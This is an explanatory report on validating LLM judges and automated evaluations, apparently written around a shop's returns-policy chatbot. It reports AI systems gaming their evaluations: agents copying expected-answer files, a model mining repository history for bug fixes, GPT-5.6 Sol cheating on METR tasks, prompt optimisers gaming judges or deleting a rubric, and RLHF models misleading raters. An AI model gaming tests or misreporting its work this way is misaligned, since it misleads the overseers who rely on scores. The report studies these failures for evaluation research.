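In an early version of the system, the software deleted the rubric from the code judge's prompt. Without a rubric, the judge wrote text that the scoring program couldn't read, so the program recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the human ratings than the judge's real scores, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The software kept using the broken prompt until a person noticed.

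A wrong label caused similar damage when a bug marked a contract as compliant even though it lacked the required tax clauses. The agent therefore lost marks for correctly pointing out that the clauses were missing, and the software then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) looked for gaming in two programs that improve prompts automatically, TextGrad and their own PrefPO. Both programs rewrote prompts for 148 tasks so that the answers would meet requirements such as a minimum length. Their pass rates were similar, at 84.5 per cent for TextGrad and 82.4 per cent for PrefPO, and did not reveal the gaming that GPT-4.1 flagged in 86 per cent of TextGrad's prompts and 37 per cent of PrefPO's. The size of the gap in flagged prompts is uncertain, because the researchers work for the company that built PrefPO and the flags come from an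 LLM judge.

People can read a prompt, unlike a trained model's weights, but its effects are still hard to predict. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), a follow-up paper without new experiments, points out that one added line can change a model's behaviour a lot, while a long addition may do very little. A bad line in a shared prompt affects every later reply until staff restore the old version, which is easy to do.

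### Agents that find the answers

Some of the agents in Wahi's first study could open files, and the folders they worked in contained saved results from earlier tests, including the expected answers. The agents found these files and copied the answers. On six sets of cases, the runs with access to the answers all scored 100 per cent, while runs without access scored between 35.3 and 88.9 per cent.

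Wahi noticed the cheating because a faulty test case required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. An agent doing an honest review would not do that, so one that passed had almost certainly seen the answer.

The loss of file tools may explain some of the gap between the two kinds of run. For the clean runs, Wahi deleted the saved results but also took away the agents' file tools, and some agents kept trying to open files until they ran out of time. But this can't explain how the agents that kept their tools passed an impossible case.

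Other agents have found similar shortcuts. Lambert's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* describes an open model that searched a software project's stored history for the real fix to the bug it was supposed to solve. It did this in 24 per cent of its attempts at SWE-bench problems.

Cheating can also make it impossible to tell how capable a model is. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy as cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software.

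| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives GPT-5.6 a result of 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, the model would be far ahead of both.

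METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. The highest is well beyond the range that its tasks can measure reliably. Discarding the cheating runs leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The lowest figure depends on how much of the cheating METR detected, since any cheating it missed would count as success. That figure could also be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it without cheating.

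METR relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, to conclude that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals. It also thinks the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so a cheating rate reflects the test as well as the model.

### Tuning the judge to a small sample

Developers can also overfit the judge itself. Wahi's team tuned the code judge's prompt on 15 folders of code until its ratings exactly matched those of senior engineers 80 per cent of the time. On all 54 folders, the same prompt matched the reference ratings only 51.9 per cent of the time. If the judge still matched on 12 of the original 15, it matched on only 16 of the other 39, or 41 per cent.

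Overfitting may not explain the whole drop, because engineers had rated only the original 15 folders. A model tuned to imitate the engineers rated the other 39, and its ratings were off by 0.3 points on average even where Wahi could check them. Some of the mismatches could therefore be that model's mistakes rather than the judge's.

Four rounds of revisions to the rubric did not improve agreement on the full set, which started at 46.3 per cent and stayed between 42.6 and 46.3. Agreement rose to 51.9 per cent only when the judge had to write its reasons before its score. Wahi calls this the most effective change, but the gain was three matches, from 25 to 28, in a single run.

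### Whether fixed checks should have the last word

Wahi concludes that an LLM judge should only advise on decisions made by fixed rules. In the system built on this principle, a simple program first checks each proposed edit to a prompt. It rejects edits that add more than one example, normally allows at most two changes to the instructions, and looks for wording that would have the agent open files or run commands. It also checks that the output format still works. An LLM reviews the edit next but can't overrule a rejection. The software then applies the edit, reruns the tests, and restores the old prompt if the pass rate has fallen.

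Over about 50 rounds of editing, Wahi counted 13 rejections and reversals. In six of them, the LLM had approved an edit that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent. These six are good evidence for rerunning the tests, because they show that a reviewer often can't tell what an edit will do by reading it.

The other seven are less impressive. Two edits broke a limit on examples that was stricter than the one given to the model that wrote them. Another was the deleted rubric, which the software had originally adopted. Wahi also leaves a comparison with an ordinary prompt-improving program to a separate paper.

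A more basic problem is that the final check relies on a score that can be wrong. The check keeps an edit if the pass rate hasn't fallen, and in some of the sets an LLM judge decides what passes. If the shop used this check with its judge's score, it would keep a prompt that filled every reply with words that raise that score. A wrong label can also lead the check to the wrong decision, as the deleted tax rules show.

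The result of a fixed check should be final for anything a program can verify directly, such as whether the payment system has issued a refund. Fixed checks can also stop an agent from opening the answer file. The judge or a person still has to decide whether an explanation is good, because fixed checks can't determine that.

Wahi's most original suggestion is to include a few cases that no honest agent can pass, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. This could catch kinds of cheating that nobody has thought of, although an agent that recognised these cases could fail them on purpose.

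### AlpacaEval and the length of answers

AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark in the early years of chatbots, shows how easily a prompt could change a judge's score. For each of its 805 instructions, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compared the tested model's answer with GPT-4 Turbo's own and estimated the probability that the tested model's answer was better. The average of these probabilities was the model's win rate.

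The designers knew that the judge scored long answers higher, but they didn't correct for this at first because people showed a similar preference. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) later measured the effect in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers, 50 per cent by definition, fell to 22.9 per cent when they prompted it for concise answers and rose to 64.3 per cent when they prompted it for as much detail as possible.

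Dubois and colleagues corrected for length with a regression. In simplified form, the probability that the tested model wins is

P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q + φ × tanh(ΔL / σ)))).

Here q covers the model's quality and the difficulty of the instruction, ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, σ is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how strongly length affects the judge. The tanh function levels off, so making a very long answer even longer has little further effect. Setting ΔL to 0 gives the corrected win rate. If q is 0, φ is 1 and the model's answer is longer by one standard deviation, the judge would prefer it 68 per cent of the time, and the correction lowers this to 50 per cent.

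With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 per cent across the three prompts. The benchmark's rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though a difference that size could be chance (p = 0.07). The models that lost the most places were open-source ones trained on human preferences. Dubois and colleagues think this fits the idea that the models' developers had exploited the length bias. But training on human preferences can lengthen answers even if developers aren't trying to raise their AlpacaEval scores.

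Removing the whole effect of length from scores may overcorrect. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* argues that longer answers win partly because they contain more information, which users may want.

The correction also dealt with only one weakness. Zheng, Pang and colleagues later showed in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that a single output, repeated for every instruction, could still score well on AlpacaEval and similar benchmarks.

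Some papers, including RubricArmor, still use AlpacaEval. But Lambert places it in an earlier era and lists benchmarks of professional work, including Terminal-Bench, GDPval and APEX, as the current standard. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience in their industries wrote the GDPval tasks. Companies also still have people compare models directly to measure what benchmarks miss.

### Vendors that test their own scores

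A company that sells a trust score usually picks the test questions, the labels, the competing methods and the version it reports, so it can get a flattering result without being dishonest. Suppose a vendor builds ten versions of a score that each catch 80 per cent of wrong replies, and tests each version on a separate sample of 200 wrong replies. By chance alone, the best of the ten results will average about 84 per cent. If the vendor reports only that result, customers will expect the score to catch more wrong replies than it does.

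Many of the published results on trust scores, including those for Cleanlab's CONSTRUCT, come from people with products to sell. Some tests are very small. In *Qualixar OS*, Bhardwaj (2026) reports 100 per cent accuracy for a system that runs teams of AI agents, on 20 tasks designed for the purpose. A system that fails 14 per cent of the time would have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 20. The system also includes "Goodhart detection" for its judges, but its score on these tasks doesn't show that this feature works.

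Large AI companies face the same temptation. According to Lambert, they tune their models on about 50 priority tests, and none discloses which public benchmarks it used for tuning and which it held back. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) wrote that investors were judging billions of dollars of investment by Chatbot Arena's rankings. Critics had accused the site of letting companies test models privately, without disclosure, and then publish only their best scores.

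An outside tester reduces the conflict of interest but may not remove it. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential details and did not lead METR to change any of its conclusions. It also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

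### Hidden judges, rotation and human review

One defence is to keep a second judge hidden from whoever is tuning the prompt. Some evidence suggests that this exposes gaming. In the rubric-training experiments at Scale AI, a separate panel of judges showed that much of the progress measured by a weak judge wasn't real.

Wahi hid some of the test cases instead. The largest set had 81 cases for tuning and 19 hidden cases. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the tuning cases and by 10.5 points on the hidden ones. This suggests that the improvement was general, but 10.5 points is only two of the 19 cases. The smaller sets had at most eight hidden cases, and some had none.

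If the shop rejects every prompt that the hidden judge scores poorly and tries again, it will gradually tune the bot to that judge as well. Wahi's system has this weakness, because the editing model gets a reason for each rejection and up to three attempts. An edit that passes on the third attempt may be more likely to pass the review without being any better. Hiding the test questions isn't enough to prevent gaming either, because the constant outputs that scored well on AlpacaEval didn't depend on knowing the questions.

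Another defence is to use several judges or switch between them. A prompt full of words that one judge scores highly should gain less if another judge scores the next round. But this doesn't help with biases the judges share, such as giving higher scores to confident answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) cites two studies in which combining several reward models reduced gaming but didn't eliminate it. The evidence for switching judges is more indirect. Rubric dropout, which changes the criteria instead of the judge, slowed the decline in quality during training but didn't prevent it. Switching judges also makes scores harder to compare over time.

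Human review can catch errors that all the judges share, and a person found the deleted rubric in Wahi's study. But developers can also tune models to win people's votes. In 2025 Chatbot Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that a version of Llama 4 on the site was customised for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The site then changed its rules. After choosing a prompt, the shop can reduce this risk by having people check a random sample of replies against the returns policy, and by not using that sample to choose the next prompt.

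## What a validation study against human judgement must contain

The shop can turn a spot check of its bot's replies into a validation study by having people and the judge score the same replies, under a plan it writes before anyone sees the results. The plan should cover what the score means, how the shop will use it, which replies and raters to include, and what result would count as failure.

### The property and the use

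"Quality" is too vague to validate. For the shop, a better property is whether a reply states the returns policy correctly, according to the policy page on the day the customer asked. A rater can check this, and two raters who disagree can find out why. Under this definition, a curt reply can pass if it states the policy correctly.

What the study has to measure depends on how the shop will use the score.

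| Use of the score | Replies to label | Result that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a monthly average | A random sample from each version of the bot | Difference between the human and judge averages |
| Blocking bad replies | Plenty of bad replies as well as good ones | Shares of bad replies accepted and good replies rejected |
| Choosing among several replies | All the candidate replies to the same questions | Quality of the chosen replies compared with a random choice |
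| Training the bot | Replies from before and after training | Change in the share that people accept |

### Replies and raters

The replies should answer real customers' questions, because questions that staff make up are usually tidier than real ones such as "bought kettle 3 wks ago, box gone, can i". They should also come from every system the shop wants to compare, because Fiedler's tests showed that one model's error rates can badly distort another model's score.

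A random sample contains few examples of anything rare. Suppose 5 per cent of customers write in Spanish, and the judge scores 96 per cent of the English replies correctly but only 60 per cent of the Spanish ones. Its overall accuracy is 94 per cent, which looks fine, and a random sample of 200 replies would include only about ten in Spanish. The shop could instead label 100 Spanish replies, report the judge's error rates on them separately, and weight them at 5 per cent in the overall figure.

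Raters must be able to recognise the property being scored. Any careful reader can check a reply against a returns policy, but judging a lesson plan takes experience. Edgell and colleagues recruited their 221 practitioners from 45 countries and six professional groups, including teachers and assessment specialists.

Raters should not know which bot wrote a reply, what score the judge gave it or what the other raters decided. A rater who sees a score of 0.92 beside a reply may check it less carefully. Each reply also needs several raters. If raters are each right 90 per cent of the time and make independent errors, a majority of three is right 97 per cent of the time. Using the majority verdict is also fairer to the judge, since even a perfect judge would agree with a single rater only 90 per cent of the time.

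The shop should choose its measure and set the pass mark before it collects any ratings. In Zhu and Zhang's ranking test, the judge looked stable on one measure and unstable on another, so anyone who picked the measure afterwards could have reported either result. If the shop uses the judge as a gate, it might require 95 per cent confidence that the judge accepts fewer than 5 per cent of bad replies. Staff who want to adjust the judge's prompt should do so using replies that are not in the study.

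### When more than one rating is defensible

Suppose three raters split two to one on the reply "You can return it within 30 days", which leaves out "of purchase". *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three possible causes. A rater may have made a careless mistake. The raters may interpret the task differently, for example if only some of them count an incomplete answer as correct. Or a rater may find both verdicts reasonable and choose one only because the form requires a single answer.

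Clearer questions and instructions can remove some of this disagreement. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, an earlier workshop paper, distinguishes ambiguity, where context is missing, from vagueness, where a concept is poorly defined. For example, "Can I still return it?" is ambiguous if the rater doesn't know the purchase date, and "helpful" is vague until the shop defines it. The shop could also rule that a reply may leave out "of purchase".

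Guerdan and colleagues recommend response sets for cases where two verdicts remain reasonable, so that raters can tick every verdict they accept. Suppose ten raters judge the 30-day reply. Four would tick only "correct", one would tick only "incorrect", and five would tick both, so nine accept "correct" and six accept "incorrect". If the form allows only one answer, the result depends on the five who would tick both. The reply is judged incorrect by 6 votes to 4 if they all choose the stricter verdict, and correct by 9 to 1 if they all choose the more lenient one.

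In their model, the forced choices for an item are

o = F E θ,

where θ is the share of raters who would tick each set of verdicts after careful thought, E gives the chances of ticking a different set by mistake, and F gives the chances of picking each verdict from a set. They prove that even if nobody makes mistakes, θ can't be recovered from o unless the form has an option for every possible set. For a yes-or-no question, it is enough to add "maybe" and instruct raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

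Forcing raters to choose one verdict can also lead the shop to pick the wrong judge. Suppose only one verdict is defensible for 80 of 100 replies, either verdict is defensible for the other 20, and the raters always reject those 20. Judge A gets all 80 clear cases right and accepts the 20 unclear ones. Judge B rejects the 20 unclear ones but gets 10 of the clear cases wrong. Judge B agrees with the raters on 90 replies and judge A on only 80, so the shop would pick judge B, even though every verdict judge A gave was defensible.

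The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tested nine commercial models on 11 real rating tasks. Validation with forced choices sometimes picked a judge that performed as much as 31 per cent worse than the one picked using response sets. That figure shouldn't be taken as typical, and the effect is probably small when raters can look up the answer. With response sets, the shop must also decide when to block a reply. If it blocks any reply that at least half of the raters could reasonably call incorrect, it will block the 30-day reply, although nine out of ten raters would also accept "correct".

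### The alternative annotator test

Raters who disagree with each other can't all agree with the judge, so the shop needs to know how much disagreement is acceptable. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, answer this by comparing the judge with each human rater in turn. They recommend at least three raters and between 50 and 100 items. For the shop, the test would work like this:

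1. Leave out one rater, Ana. For each reply, calculate the share of the other raters who agree with Ana and the share who agree with the judge.
2. Record 1 if Ana's share is higher, −1 if the judge's is higher and 0 if they are equal. The average of these numbers is d̄.
3. Choose a margin ε, which allows for the lower cost of using the judge, and calculate t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n), where s is the standard deviation of the numbers and n is the number of replies. The judge beats Ana if t is far enough below zero.
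4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests (the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure).
5. Pass the judge if it beats at least half of the raters.

Suppose the others agree more with Ana on 10 of 100 replies, more with the judge on 6, and equally with both on 84. Then d̄ is 0.04 and s is 0.40. With the margin ε set at 0.2, t is −4.0 and the judge beats Ana. With ε at 0.1, t is −1.5, which isn't low enough for the judge to beat her. The judge can beat Ana even though it agrees with the others slightly less than she does, and the result depends on ε, so the shop should fix it in advance.

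Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four prompting techniques on ten datasets. At least one combination passed on nine of the datasets, but with up to 24 attempts per dataset, some of these passes may have been due to chance. A team that tries many judges should test the winner again on new replies.

The test assumes that the raters' collective view is a good stand-in for the truth. It compares the judge with the raters, so a judge can pass more easily if the raters are careless. It can also pass a useless judge when bad replies are rare. Suppose 95 of 100 replies are good, and three raters each catch all five bad ones but wrongly reject three good ones, with no overlap between raters. A judge that accepts everything does worse than each rater on five replies and better on three, so d̄ is only 0.02. With ε at 0.1, t is −2.8 for every rater and the judge passes. Calderon and colleagues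 propose a modified version for unbalanced labels, which a shop would need if its bot rarely gave bad replies.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer test from a team that includes all three developers of the original. Omar and colleagues say it removes the original test's requirement that the same people rate every item. The software repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human ratings for each, and replaces one with the judge's rating. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. The judge passes if, in at least about 95 per cent of the resamples, the replacement increases disagreement (1 minus alpha) by no more than a set limit, which is a tenth by default.

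This test would catch the program that accepts every reply. The three raters in that example have an alpha of 0.59, so the allowed drop is 0.04. Replacing one rating per reply with an automatic acceptance lowers alpha to about 0.28.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, prompting them to reason step by step. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 if each judge could use its best prompting technique. Results varied widely by task. All 11 judges passed on one text dataset, while on another, where human agreement was 0.90, even the best judge reduced it to 0.61. On a set of images with known labels, 9 combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average rater, and 8 of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test separates better judges from worse ones, although it comes from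 one dataset.

Passing the test means little when the human raters hardly agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. A judge can also pass by agreeing with the largest group of raters. If the shop wants its judge to reflect the views of both older and younger customers, it can run the test separately on each group's ratings, with at least three ratings per reply from each group.

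### How many replies to label

To estimate an agreement rate p to within a margin m, with 95 per cent confidence, the shop needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

labelled replies. For 85 per cent agreement and a margin of 5 points, that is 196. Halving the margin to 2.5 points takes 784. The formula treats the replies as independent, so 196 replies from 20 long conversations would give a less precise estimate. If the shop wants the same precision for English and Spanish separately, it needs about 196 replies in each language, assuming similar agreement.

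Around 200 replies is also reasonable for the newer annotator test. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, judges that were better than the human raters passed the test 88 per cent of the time with 100 items and 98 per cent with 200. Worse judges passed less than 5 per cent of the time. Tasks with only two possible labels or few ratings per item need more items.

A sample large enough to measure agreement can be far too small to validate a judge used as a gate. If 10 per cent of replies are bad, a random sample of 196 will include about 20 bad ones. If the judge rejects 18 of those 20, its true negative rate in the sample is 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 70 to 97 per cent.

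Even a judge that makes no mistakes in the test needs many bad replies to prove itself. If it accepts none of n bad replies, the shop can be 95 per cent confident that its false acceptance rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3/n. With 300 bad replies, the bound is about 1 per cent. If the judge accepts just one of the 300, the bound rises to about 1.6 per cent. The shop's proposed limit of 5 per cent takes 59 bad replies if the judge accepts none of them, or 93 if it accepts one.

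The shop would have to label about 3,000 randomly chosen replies from this bot to find 300 bad ones. It could save work by searching complaints for bad replies or by editing good replies to make them wrong. But these errors may be easier or harder for the judge to catch than ordinary ones, so the 1 per cent bound would apply only to errors of the kind tested. The shop should report the results for planted errors separately and still label some random replies.

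### What the Minimum Viable Validation Protocol covers

Norman and colleagues drew a five-step checklist, the Minimum Viable Validation Protocol, from their audit of 21 judges. Suppose the shop has a judge that compares the old bot's replies with a new bot's.

| Step | What the shop would do | What the step doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Treat kappa or Krippendorff's alpha as the main result | Compare the judge's choices with those of its staff | A minimum value or sample size |
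| Measure position bias | Show each pair in both orders and check that the first reply wins about half the time | Flips in opposite directions that cancel out |
| Repeat the test at least three times at temperature 0, with caching off | Run the same pairs again and compare the verdicts | Errors that the judge repeats every time |
| Use at least two benchmarks, covering preference and correctness | Run MT-Bench and JudgeBench, for example | Questions about the shop's own policy |
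| If repeat agreement is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 | Investigate a judge that is stable but biased | Biases other than position |

The checklist takes little effort and catches some bad judges, such as Qwen 3 8B, which would have failed the last step. But the shop could complete all five steps using public benchmarks and their labels, without anyone reading a single reply from its bot. If the judge scored single replies, there would be no order to swap, so the second and fifth steps wouldn't apply.

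The protocol also omits several things that a gate needs, including separate error rates for good and bad replies, results by subgroup, edit tests and a calibration check. Norman and colleagues left calibration for later because most of the providers they used don't supply token probabilities. They call the protocol a minimum, so these omissions aren't mistakes, but passing it isn't enough reason to let a judge block replies.

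### New labels after selection or training

If the shop uses the score to pick replies or train the bot, the original study no longer covers the replies that matter. In the medical training runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weak judge's accuracy before training poorly predicted how often the policy would exploit the judge's mistakes. The shop therefore needs human labels on replies written after training, or on those chosen by best-of-n selection.

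A validation study should mix replies from the newer bot with replies from the original and have the same people rate both sets blind. Raters can become stricter or more lenient over time, so comparing new ratings with last year's could produce a false gain or hide a real one.

Suppose people label 400 replies from before training and 400 from after it. The judge's acceptance rate rises from 70 to 85 per cent, while the share that people accept rises from 70 to 72. The margin of error on that 2-point rise is about 6 points, so the shop can't tell whether the bot improved at all, though it can tell that most of the judge's 15-point gain wasn't real. If it trains on the same judge's scores again, it will need another set of labels afterwards.

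The plan should also list the events that trigger a new study, including a new judge model, a change to the judging prompt or rubric, a new version of the bot, and a change to the returns policy. The shop should schedule regular studies too, perhaps every three months, because some changes happen without notice. Norman and colleagues warn that providers can update the models they host, sometimes silently, and they describe their own results as a snapshot of five weeks in March and April 2026.

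Between studies, the shop could have the judge rescore the same 100 labelled replies every week. If more verdicts change than in the original repeat tests, the judge has probably changed. This check costs little, but it can't detect new kinds of mistakes by the bot because the 100 replies stay the same.

### Errors that human raters miss

A validation study treats the raters' verdicts as correct, but they are sometimes wrong. For example, the software maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had accepted. The average rater was right 94 per cent of the time on the images with known labels that Omar and colleagues used.

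Having several people rate each item mostly cancels out random mistakes like these, but not mistakes the raters share, which a persuasive wrong answer can produce. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reported that training a model on human feedback could make people more likely to accept its wrong answers without making the answers more accurate. This is a particular problem for the labels collected after training, since the bot may have learned to sound convincing to people as well as to the judge.

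Mistakes that raters share are especially harmful when the judge makes them too. Suppose a sample contains 300 bad replies, and the raters mislabel 30 of them as good. The judge accepts the same 30 and rejects the other 270. The study therefore counts no false acceptances among the 270 replies labelled bad and puts the judge's false acceptance rate below 1.1 per cent, when the real rate is 10 per cent. Adding raters who make the same mistakes wouldn't correct the estimate.

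Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by people and the judge limits every test based on human ratings. When they simulated such a bias, their test still passed worse judges less than 5 per cent of the time. This is somewhat reassuring, but the simulation doesn't show how often real people and models make the same mistakes.

The shop can measure its raters' errors by planting replies with known mistakes among the real ones. Some mistakes should be obvious, such as a 60-day limit, and others should be hidden in long, confident explanations. If raters miss 10 per cent of the planted mistakes, the shop shouldn't claim that its judge accepts only 1 per cent of bad replies. Raters will probably miss fewer if they have enough time and must cite the policy sentence that supports each verdict. This works less well for judging qualities such as whether medical advice is good, because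 there may be no single document to check against.

### Testing a judge without labels

Suitable raters are sometimes hard to find, for example in a language few people speak. *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators* (de Wynter, 2026) proposes a test for such cases that needs no labelled data. The test borrows from cryptographic proofs in which one side shows that it knows a secret by answering challenges.

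The test assumes that the correct label follows from a rubric and a rule for combining its criteria, such as a majority vote. For each item, the judge produces a second, similar item and a label that should fit both. The judge can't change either once the round begins. A verifier then picks one of two checks at random. One checks that each relevant part of the original item has a counterpart in the new item that gets the same result on every criterion. The other checks that the two complete items get the same results on the rubric. The judge fails the item if it fails any round.

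According to de Wynter's proof, a judge that doesn't know the correct labels has a (1/4)^r chance of passing r rounds, or 1.6 per cent for three rounds. This seems to assume that the judge can't reliably pass either of the two challenges. If it could always pass one, and the challenge were chosen at random each round, it would pass one round half the time and three rounds 12.5 per cent of the time.

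De Wynter tried the test on strings of 0s and 1s, labelled by a majority vote of the criteria. A decision tree (a simple program that learns a series of yes-or-no rules) passed on 100 per cent of the kind of items it had learned and 5 per cent of an unfamiliar kind. The language model o3-mini passed on 81 per cent and 28 per cent. So the pass rate did distinguish the familiar task from the unfamiliar one for both judges. But o3-mini had to choose its second items from existing examples, because it did much worse when it wrote its own. A good judge could therefore fail the test because it is bad at writing examples.

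The verifier would be a bigger problem for the shop, because in this experiment it was a program that matched strings against rules. Such a program can check whether a reply contains "30 days" but can't reliably tell whether the reply invents a condition. The shop would need a person or another judge to check that, and the second judge would need validating too.

The guarantee also depends on the rubric. De Wynter says that when users write their own rubric, the result shows trustworthiness relative to that rubric and not to an unknown truth. A judge could therefore pass every round even if the rubric is out of date.

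So the test can show at most that a judge applies stated criteria consistently, but that could still save scarce raters' time. De Wynter also applied the test to West Frisian, a language with little labelled data. A company with only one Frisian-speaking employee could use the test to discard the worst judges, then have that employee label replies to check the rest.
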